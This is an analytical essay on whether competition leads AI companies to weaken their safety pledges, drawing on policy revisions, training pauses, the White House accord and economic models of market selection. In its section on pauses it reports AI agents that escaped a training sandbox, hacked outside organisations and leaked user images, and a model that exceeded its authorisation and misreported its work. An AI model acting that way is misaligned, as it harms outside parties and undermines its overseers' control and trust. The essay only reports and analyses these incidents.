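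Not all the companies fully met the deadline. Meta published its policy in time. xAI published a draft and said a final version would follow within three months, but took about six. Google had a policy, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitment.

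### How the companies revised their promises

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each added a clause about rivals to their safety policies:

- In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would then be small.
- In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
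- In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic argues that "they'll do it anyway", but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that claim has to be almost exactly true to justify carrying on. Once one developer has released a system that could help a terrorist, a second such system may add little risk. It adds a good deal, however, if it is easier to use or if the first developer might otherwise have withdrawn its own under pressure. When every company has a clause letting it loosen its rules in response to competitors, the least careful company can cause all of them to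 do so. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, although OpenAI alone decides whether they are met.

Around the same time, OpenAI cut the time its safety testers had to examine new models from six months for GPT-4 to days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested nearly final versions. Automation can shorten testing, and a small update needs less of it than a new generation does. But the complaints came from people doing the testing, and OpenAI was racing Google, Meta and xAI.

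The early rules burdened a company at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, which included classifiers that block help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Eight days earlier, it had relaxed a part of that level's security standard that it might have struggled to meet. The standard no longer required protection against insiders with standing access to the systems that handle a model's weights.

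In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. In place of that promise, it offered regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It said it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

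Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of the goals it has completed or changed. One goal was to develop an internal way to break through its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 and reported success in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. It did better on this goal than most companies have on vaguer promises. But missing a target date doesn't stop a training run, as the old pledge would have.

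### Computing power for safety research

A lab's computing power is limited, so the share it gives to safety research is a fairly direct measure of its priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for this work, after both of the team's leaders left. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

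Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the promised computing power would have been a smaller share of its total each year, because the 20 percent referred to what the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every six months, the rate that Gan assumes for racing labs, it would have grown 64-fold by July 2026. The entire four-year commitment would then have equalled about 0.3 percent of the company's computing power.

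Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If research takes half of the company's computing power, safety work gets 3 percent of the total. Gan assumes 5 percent for his racing labs, which looks roughly right or slightly high. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety, and its prospectus gave investors no figure.

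### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies, including all five American frontier developers, on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety policies and plans for controlling superhuman systems. The experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI and Meta got a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

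No company scored above a C+ in the July 2026 edition, the same top grade as a year earlier. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments and were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The top grade can't have been very sensitive to this change, which the evaluators thought was the most important. Better testing or fuller reports may have offset weaker promises in the overall average.

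The index is limited because it rewards companies for publishing things and can record broken promises only by companies that made them. The institute also campaigns, including by organising an October 2025 call to ban developing superintelligence, so its choice of indicators may reflect its views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI got one of the D grades, was an early supporter of the institute. Companies have mostly not engaged with the details. A Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep improving safety in step with capabilities, and xAI sent what looked like an automated message, "Legacy media lies", according to Republic World's *AI Companies’ Safety Practices Fail To Meet Global Standards, Study Shows* (2025).

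### When companies held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed themselves down several times, and any fair test of the argument has to count those cases too.

| What the company did in 2026 | How long | Did an incident come first? | Cost, by the company's account | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Mythos | February to June | None cited | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months | Anyone could see the release date, but not the reasons |
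| OpenAI paused part of its training (August) | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in | No figure | OpenAI |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks | Yes, its models had hacked three organisations | No figure | Anthropic |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | Until it had better safeguards | Yes, an agent reached the internet | A "real competitive cost" | OpenAI |
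| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No new date | Poor results in internal tests | No figure | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks | No, according to Amodei | No figure | Anthropic |
| Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new model in research | 14 days per model | No | No figure | No named checker |

OpenAI acted after problems had occurred. In August it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September an agent escaped a closed environment during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and paused work on its most capable ones the same day it admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images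 from ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times.

OpenAI's best example of restraint is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release it gave up even though the model had hurt nobody outside the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what kind of work it had done. But OpenAI still had another new model to sell, released on 22 September. An agent that exceeds its instructions would also annoy business customers, so even a purely commercial firm would have some reason to wait.

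Anthropic's longest delay was also its least visible. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead. A delay of about four months is long when the leading companies are only a few months apart. Like the other estimates of how much ground a delay lost, this one comes from the company itself, which wants credit for delaying.

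The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November got much more attention. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. He said the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", WPXI reported. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety projects, and that the company has set up restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, though Scripps News noted that it had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

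Anthropic had already told investors about what seems to be the same delay. Its October prospectus disclosed a postponement of more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of its model weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The public benefits from this protection, since a stolen model could reach criminals or hostile states. But even a company indifferent to outsiders would want to stop thieves from copying its main product, so this part of the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a pause to protect outsiders would be.

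In Gan's model, a month's delay costs one of three evenly matched labs about 2.75 percent of its value. Six weeks would therefore cost about 3.8 percent, or roughly $50 billion at Anthropic's value of about $1.3 trillion. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can use the time to prepare and may catch up later. Investors drove the shares up on the day, so they didn't treat the delay as a loss of that size.

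The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic's research very little for now. Suppose Anthropic's researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the previous model as they would without AI, and 2 times as fast with a new one. Waiting 14 days to use the new model loses 2.8 days of unaided work, which the new model makes up in 1.4 days. If the new model raised their speed from 2 times to 4 times, the wait would set them back 7 days. So the delay will grow once AI begins to speed up AI research sharply, which is when Anthropic says the rule is needed and when the company will be most tempted to drop it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

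Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can verify none of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The waiting rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities work. The essay concedes that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

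Its other complaint, that Anthropic's warnings always come near a product launch or a share sale, is weaker. Anthropic released four models or updates between 1 September and 9 November, so almost any announcement would have fallen close to one of them.

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these doubts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify whether it was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI then promised the same. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but the company redacted from their report most of the evidence they found most informative. thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered the access it promised, mainly because each has intellectual property to protect. If he is right, commercial rivalry has weakened the commitment that was meant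 to let outsiders check the others.

### The White House accord

The companies' latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Under it, each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. Each is also to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The signatories wrote that they would do this whether or not the law required it, and that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

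The accord is stronger on auditors and boards than the 2023 commitments, which mentioned neither board committees nor auditors of a company's controls. It also includes xAI, which did not sign in 2023. But the companies have dropped other commitments. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press in the report on KSL that the 2023 text contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The accord also has no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to hold a model back, which were the core of the Seoul commitments.

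The accord also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to set their own standards. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were writing their own auditing standards when they could have asked for more oversight from the centre. Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, much as the New York garages did. The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, which is the weakness Gan's model shows.

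*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The White House did not directly answer the Associated Press when it asked how officials would monitor the companies. A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating several AI companies. But the Commission would have to find out that a company had broken its promise and show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

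California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less in that framework. thezvi says that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, one document for the law and another "for real". A company could fairly answer that a legally enforceable policy needs more cautious drafting. But having two documents lets Anthropic revise its more ambitious promises without breaking the enforceable ones.

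In October, Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic had been proposing to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of the model causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and by the end of November Amodei was writing that states should be free to go further in most areas.

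### Badly designed rules or competition

The companies that weakened their promises say they wrote their early policies before anyone had much experience measuring dangerous capabilities, and have improved them since. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the most dangerous models without the rest of the industry.

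Only the first of these is about measuring danger, and it is a fair point. With Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic could neither establish nor rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the stricter safeguards. The other two are about what rivals do and whether a government forces them to change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

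If bad design were the main cause, we would expect some revisions to tighten the rules and others to loosen them. The lists of dangers changed in roughly this way, and careful people could make either kind of change. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem by other means. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, to its own framework.

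Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each began with a rule for stopping that depended on how dangerous its own model was, and each later added a condition that depended on what other companies did. Anthropic went furthest by making a delay depend on its lead over competitors. If a vague threshold had been a company's only difficulty, it could have written a clearer one without considering how far ahead it was.

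The best defence of the companies is that the condition corrects a flaw in the early rules, which didn't account for competition. If a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will lead the field, which might be worse for everybody. That may excuse the companies, but it depends on the critics' premise that a firm in a race can't be expected to keep a promise alone when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It also assumes that stopping alone does little good. In Gan's model, however, even one lab slowing alone makes a catastrophe much less likely, though that lab loses a great deal by doing so.

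The timing of the revisions doesn't show whether competition caused them. OpenAI added its clause about rivals three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price, which suggests competitive pressure. But rules written for dangerous models start to matter only when such models are near, which is also when the rules' faults and burdens become obvious. Competition and the discovery of these problems would each predict a burst of revisions between 2024 and 2026.

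How a company behaves when it is ahead should be more informative, since a company with a safe lead loses less by being cautious. Anthropic held Mythos back when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. The delay began in the same month Anthropic adopted a policy allowing delays for a company in the lead. This fits the competitive explanation well. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. A company with that business would find stopping hardest when its rivals were close.

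OpenAI's pauses fit the argument less well, because its sales in August and September 2026 trailed Anthropic's and its rivals had strong models. It stopped after its agents broke into other people's computers and prosecutors began to take an interest. An embarrassing incident can therefore outweigh competitive pressure, at least for several weeks. This is encouraging about how companies react to small accidents, but less so about a risk that gives no warning. The promises of 2023 were meant to make companies stop before anything went wrong.

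The six-week delay is the hardest case for the critics to explain. Amodei says that no incident prompted it and that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. When the prospectus appeared in October, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down alone beyond admitting evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further than that. Amodei also claims in his second essay that at many points the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If Mythos and this delay were both real sacrifices, made within a year, they would be further evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint, though both were short and Anthropic set their length.

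These are only a few cases from two companies. Google, Meta and xAI have said much less about when they slowed down and why, so we can't tell whether they behaved worse or merely disclosed less.

Anthropic's delayed training run is due to start in January, but Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. If a rival releases a clearly better model over the winter and Anthropic still postpones the run, that would be evidence that competitive pressure is weaker than most of this record suggests. If the run starts on schedule, outsiders will learn very little, because only Anthropic knows whether the safety work was finished.

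## Whether markets select against cautious developers

Anthropic could extend its delay for a year, keep every promise it has made, and still lose much of its influence over AI, because its rivals would keep releasing better models and attract more money from customers and investors. Critics who argue from market selection expect companies that hold back to end up with a smaller share of the industry, and less careful ones to make most of the decisions, even if every company keeps its word.

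### Alchian and Friedman

The argument began with a problem for economists, who assume that firms maximise profit, although managers rarely know enough to do so and some aren't trying. Alchian (1950) answered in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that managers' reasons don't matter much, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whether their results come from calculation, habit or luck. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Eventually only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might praise their foresight.

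In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that a business will prosper and expand if it happens to act as an informed profit maximiser would. Otherwise it will lose resources, unless outsiders keep supplying them. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they all maximised profit.

Alchian had claimed less, as *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out. He argued that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is jogging. If every AI company used a fifth of its computing power for safety, any one of them could still lead the industry. A company would fall behind only if an equally capable rival used less.

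In both versions, a founder's sincerity affects the outcome only if it changes the company's results.

### From capability to computing power and back

AI companies grow through a loop. A better model attracts customers, and their spending attracts investors. The company uses the money to buy the computing power it needs to train the next model.

Anthropic has gone through this cycle quickly. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, and the Los Angeles Times credits its programming tool, Claude Code, with taking it past OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its last private funding round, and it raised another $81 billion in November. It spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

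The Journal also put Anthropic's cloud computing contracts at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, and the company can't cancel most of them. It owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage", so it would still have to pay them if a long pause drove customers away.

Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. The careful one doubles in size each year, while its rival grows to 2.5 times its size. After three years the careful company is 8 times its original size and its rival is 15.6 times, so the careful one has 34 percent of their combined size. Suppose also that computing power is proportional to size, and that the careful company always uses 20 percent of its computing power for safety while its rival always uses 5 percent.

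| Years | Careful company's share of combined size | Share of their combined computing power spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 44% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 34% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.5% |

If a careful company doubles in size every year and a careless one grows faster, the industry as a whole becomes less careful even though neither company changes its policy, because the careless company makes up a growing share of it.

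A company that would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year only doubles if it pauses for about 13 weeks of every year. If it instead paused once for six weeks, and otherwise grew as fast as a rival that started at the same size, it would have 47 percent of their combined size. The selection argument therefore applies much more strongly to a company that tests for longer every year than to one that occasionally pauses. That could change if being ahead also made a company grow faster, as it might once AI did most of the work of building better AI. Even a single delay would then keep reducing the company's share.

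### Founders and investors

The people who end up running AI companies may also be unusually relaxed about the danger. Suppose 20 teams are each able to build a system that it would be a mistake to build. Their estimates of the danger are right on average, but each team independently has a 1 in 10 chance of underestimating it badly enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one team builds the system is then 88 percent, and any team that does has misjudged the risk, even though every team is honest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse.

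Funding and staffing can add to the effect. Investors who expect a disaster are likely to put their money elsewhere, and employees who become worried are more likely to leave. In a race, the other companies then have to match the pace of the least worried one or fall behind.

Alchian gives a reason to expect the bold to do well for a time even if they are wrong. The more uncertain the world is, he writes, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had led the whole time by chance.

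Luck can look like good judgment in AI too. Suppose a shortcut makes a company grow 10 percent faster each year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of ruining it. After ten years, about 90 percent of the companies that took the shortcut would survive, and each would be 2.6 times as large as a careful company that started at the same size. Markets do weed out some careless companies, such as airlines that keep having crashes. But an AI catastrophe might happen only once, and it could destroy the careful companies as well.

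Friedman's followers might reply that investors who misjudge risk lose money to those who judge it correctly. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, set out when this is true. If investors are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible outcome, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth, because they own the claims that pay out. If they can't trade claims on some outcomes, optimists can push prices so high that accurate investors save less and may then disappear from the market.

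thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who correctly predicted human extinction would gain nothing, so the market cannot reward accurate beliefs about it. But someone who foresaw a smaller disaster, such as a $5 trillion cyberattack, could make a fortune by betting against the developer's shares.

The founding of Anthropic complicates this account of the people involved. According to the Los Angeles Times, the researchers who started it in 2021 left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. A worried person may still found an AI company if they believe they will build the technology more safely than others would. So the founders of AI companies may be unusually confident in themselves, even if they don't think AI is safe, and that confidence can be mistaken. The researchers' departure also probably left OpenAI with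 a less worried staff.

Amodei has hinted that temperament differs between companies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that he said in December 2025 that some players were "YOLOing" (gambling recklessly) and that a person who simply likes big numbers might "turn the dial too far". He named no one, but he seemed to mean his competitors.

### When selection fails

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation by building simple models of an industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Winter later worked with Richard Nelson on a model in which selection does favour profit maximisers. As Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they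 earn, so the most profitable kind of firm takes over. Economists have since found several ways for firms that don't maximise profit to survive.

Customers may pay for care, and if safety work brings in as much revenue as it costs, a careful company can grow as fast as a careless one. But customers pay mainly for the care they notice, so market selection would tend to produce companies that are more careful about everyday faults than about less visible problems.

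**Investors may be patient.** Friedman made an exception for firms that outsiders keep funding. Blume and Easley (2002) show in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* that this exception can be very large. When firms can raise money from investors, their survival depends on the wealth of the investors who favour them, so an unprofitable firm can stay in business indefinitely. In one constructed example, an investor always puts an eighth of his savings into a firm that is a fifth less productive than an available alternative. He and the firm survive unless a second investor, who never invests in that firm, starts with more than 99.9 percent of the wealth.

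AI investors have accepted large losses because they expected fast growth. Anthropic, for example, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and had an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025. A company that wanted to grow slowly would need investors who were willing to see it become smaller than its rivals, and those are much harder to find. A company's charter can protect managers from impatient shareholders, but it can't make anyone invest.

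In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Dutta and Radner studied firms whose earnings vary unpredictably. A firm that maximises the payouts its owners can expect keeps a limited reserve and pays out everything above it, because the owners could otherwise have had that money. A run of losses is almost certain to use up the reserve eventually, and the firm then fails. If the chance of such a run were 3 percent a year, half of these firms would be gone in about 23 years. Firms that pay out less, and so hold larger reserves, may survive forever. Dutta and Radner conclude that, if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost none of the firms surviving after a long time will be profit maximisers.

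Several AI companies have large reserves. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and its share sale would bring that to about $210 billion if it has spent little since. That is three times what it must pay for computing within a year, though only about a quarter of its total commitments. Anthropic could survive a long pause, but a company can survive and still lose ground to competitors, like the one in the growth example that survives comfortably with a tenth of the market. Financial prudence also doesn't guarantee that a firm is careful with its models.

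*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that when firms have market power, one may outlast the others by giving up some of its own profit to hurt them more. This could realistically happen in AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers. For example, a company might lose $1 billion by releasing a model early and cheaply if doing so cost its main rival $3 billion. The result undermines Friedman's claim that competition selects for firms that maximize profit, but it does little to support private stewardship, since a firm that gives up profit to hurt its rivals may be even less careful than one that only seeks profit. Having few rivals helps careful companies more by making it easier for them to monitor one another and slow down together.

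Markets may be slow to select against cautious developers. *Evolutionary Logics* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took a very long time to sort strong organisations from weak ones, and weaker strategies sometimes lasted because they had become established early. It also cites William Barnett's finding that large organisations can survive without being strong competitors because their size protects them. The biggest AI companies may be protected in this way. But a competitive gap that would take decades to matter between two steel companies could matter within three years between AI companies that more than double in size every year.

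Most of these conditions would keep a careful company in business but not at the frontier. To stay at the frontier, it needs customers who pay for care, rivals that are equally careful, or a large enough talent advantage to cover the cost of being careful.

### DeepSeek

The critics' clearest example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2025 it released V3.2, a model that anyone could download. DeepSeek said the model could compete with those of the top American developers, though it was slightly behind them. Transformer reported that the system card, the document that describes the model, didn't mention any safety tests before release. The company may have run tests without publishing them.

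Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the report, thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. He objected that a later model might be, and that nobody can take back a model people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards.

This case is evidence that a company can stay close to the frontier without showing anyone that it tests for safety, but not that skipping tests kept DeepSeek there. Tests cost far less than training a model, and DeepSeek had other advantages, above all its low costs. It also remained behind the American companies, which did publish safety tests. If carelessness were a large advantage, we would expect DeepSeek to have closed more of the gap.

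DeepSeek may have had more effect on its rivals' reasoning. Hashim worried that its apparent negligence would strengthen the case for American companies to race and cut corners. A careless company can thus lower its rivals' standards without outselling them. Hashim thought the apparent negligence also strengthened the case for export controls on chips. Such controls would act directly on the growth loop by denying the less careful company computing power, but they would restrict careful Chinese companies just as much.

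### Whether Anthropic won by staying cautious

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence against the simple claim that markets select against cautious developers. Its founders started it about five years after OpenAI and gave safety as their reason. Yet its reported revenue in the middle two quarters of 2026 was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, and investors valued it at about as much as OpenAI despite its reputation for caution.

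So a company can be more cautious than its main rival and still overtake it. But we can't tell from this how much its caution held it back. To find out, we would need to compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that took less care, and there isn't one.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers move quickly when a rival's models improve. thezvi thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI because some of its models disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expects it to do better with Opus 5.5, which he considers clearly the best model available. Anthropic was still growing by more than 40 percent in three months, so the harm was mild, but it could become serious if the company fell further behind. According to the Los Angeles Times, nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers who hadn't signed long-term contracts.

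Anthropic itself seems to accept much of the selection argument. In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. A company has legal reasons to warn investors about every competitive threat, so the claim may be overstated. thezvi also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Even so, it is an uncomfortable plan for a company that wants a law to slow the use of new models in AI research. If Anthropic believes what it told investors, it must expect that it would lose its place at the frontier by slowing down alone for long.

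The timing of Anthropic's growth counts against the view that it succeeded by abandoning its principles. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, while its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind was still in force. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when the rise that took it past OpenAI was already well under way. But the promise had probably done little to hold the company back until then, since there is no public record of it stopping a training run. Anthropic gave up the promise when its models were becoming dangerous enough that keeping it would start to hurt the business.

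Most of Anthropic's precautions since then have been cheaper, apart from holding back Mythos and the six-week delay. The company has therefore stayed more cautious than one that cared only about growth would probably be, but it no longer promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

Alchian expected firms to change as well as to grow or shrink. Managers copy successful rivals and drop practices that seem to hurt their own firms, so an industry can change its behavior even if none of its members fails. Selection seems to have worked this way on American AI companies so far. All five are still at or near the frontier, but three of them, including Anthropic, have rewritten their safety policies to account for what their competitors do.

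## Whether founders' missions and company charters hold

Some AI companies say they are not ordinary firms. People who were worried about AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic to develop it safely, and wrote that purpose into legal documents so that investors couldn't easily make the companies abandon it. If the documents work, cautious managers could resist pressure from market selection, because nobody who wanted the company to move faster would have the power to replace them.

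### What each legal form does

Whether a legal form can hold a company to its founders' mission depends on who has the power to enforce the mission, when they can use that power, and who can go to court if they don't.

| Legal form | Who holds the power | When it has an effect | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity's directors, who usually choose their own successors | Whenever they decide to replace the company's leaders | Mainly the state attorney general |
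| Capped profit | Nobody, because the limit is a term of the investors' contracts | Only after investors have earned the maximum | The charity that would receive the excess |
| Public benefit corporation | The company's directors | Whenever they make a major decision | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Independent trust | Trustees with no financial stake | When they elect or remove directors | At Anthropic, the company and some long-term shareholders |
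| Founder shares | The founders | At shareholder votes | The founders |

Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, they meet this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and avoid decisions that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance these interests. In a listed company, a shareholder must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At Anthropic's share price on 30 November, that threshold was about 18,800 shares.

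Shareholders have little reason to sue because a company took too much risk with other people's lives, and the people at risk can't bring such a suit themselves. The corporate form therefore protects directors who want to be careful but does little to make careless ones change.

A company can give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped the status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one.

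Unlike the other forms, a profit cap addresses the problem that shareholders can gain without limit but can lose only what they invested. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly return 20 times an investor's money, while a reckless one has a 10 percent chance of returning 500 times and otherwise returns nothing. The reckless plan returns 50 times the investment on average, so the investor prefers it. If a contract caps returns at 100 times, that average falls to 10 times, and the investor prefers the cautious plan.

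### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that the charity controlled. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with lower limits for later ones, and the charity would get the rest. The press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would multiply it about sixfold in a decade.

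The charity's directors owed a duty to its mission, not to investors, and nobody could overrule them. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held shares and had been about to sell some at an $86 billion valuation. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* also describes pressure from venture capitalists. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

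The directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but most of its value lay in employees who could resign and computers that Microsoft owned. If 700 employees had left, the charity would have controlled a company that could no longer build anything. Critics can fairly say that a board with the strongest legal powers in the industry used them once against its chief executive and had to give way within a week.

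But the affair was a poor test of whether such a board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed it concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also told employees very little about their reasons. Employees who had seen evidence that a model was dangerous might have sided with the directors, or at least not threatened to leave.

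### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. The law dedicates a charity's assets to its purpose, and the state's attorney general can go to court to protect them. Former employees and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control.

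OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the company no longer caps investors' profits.

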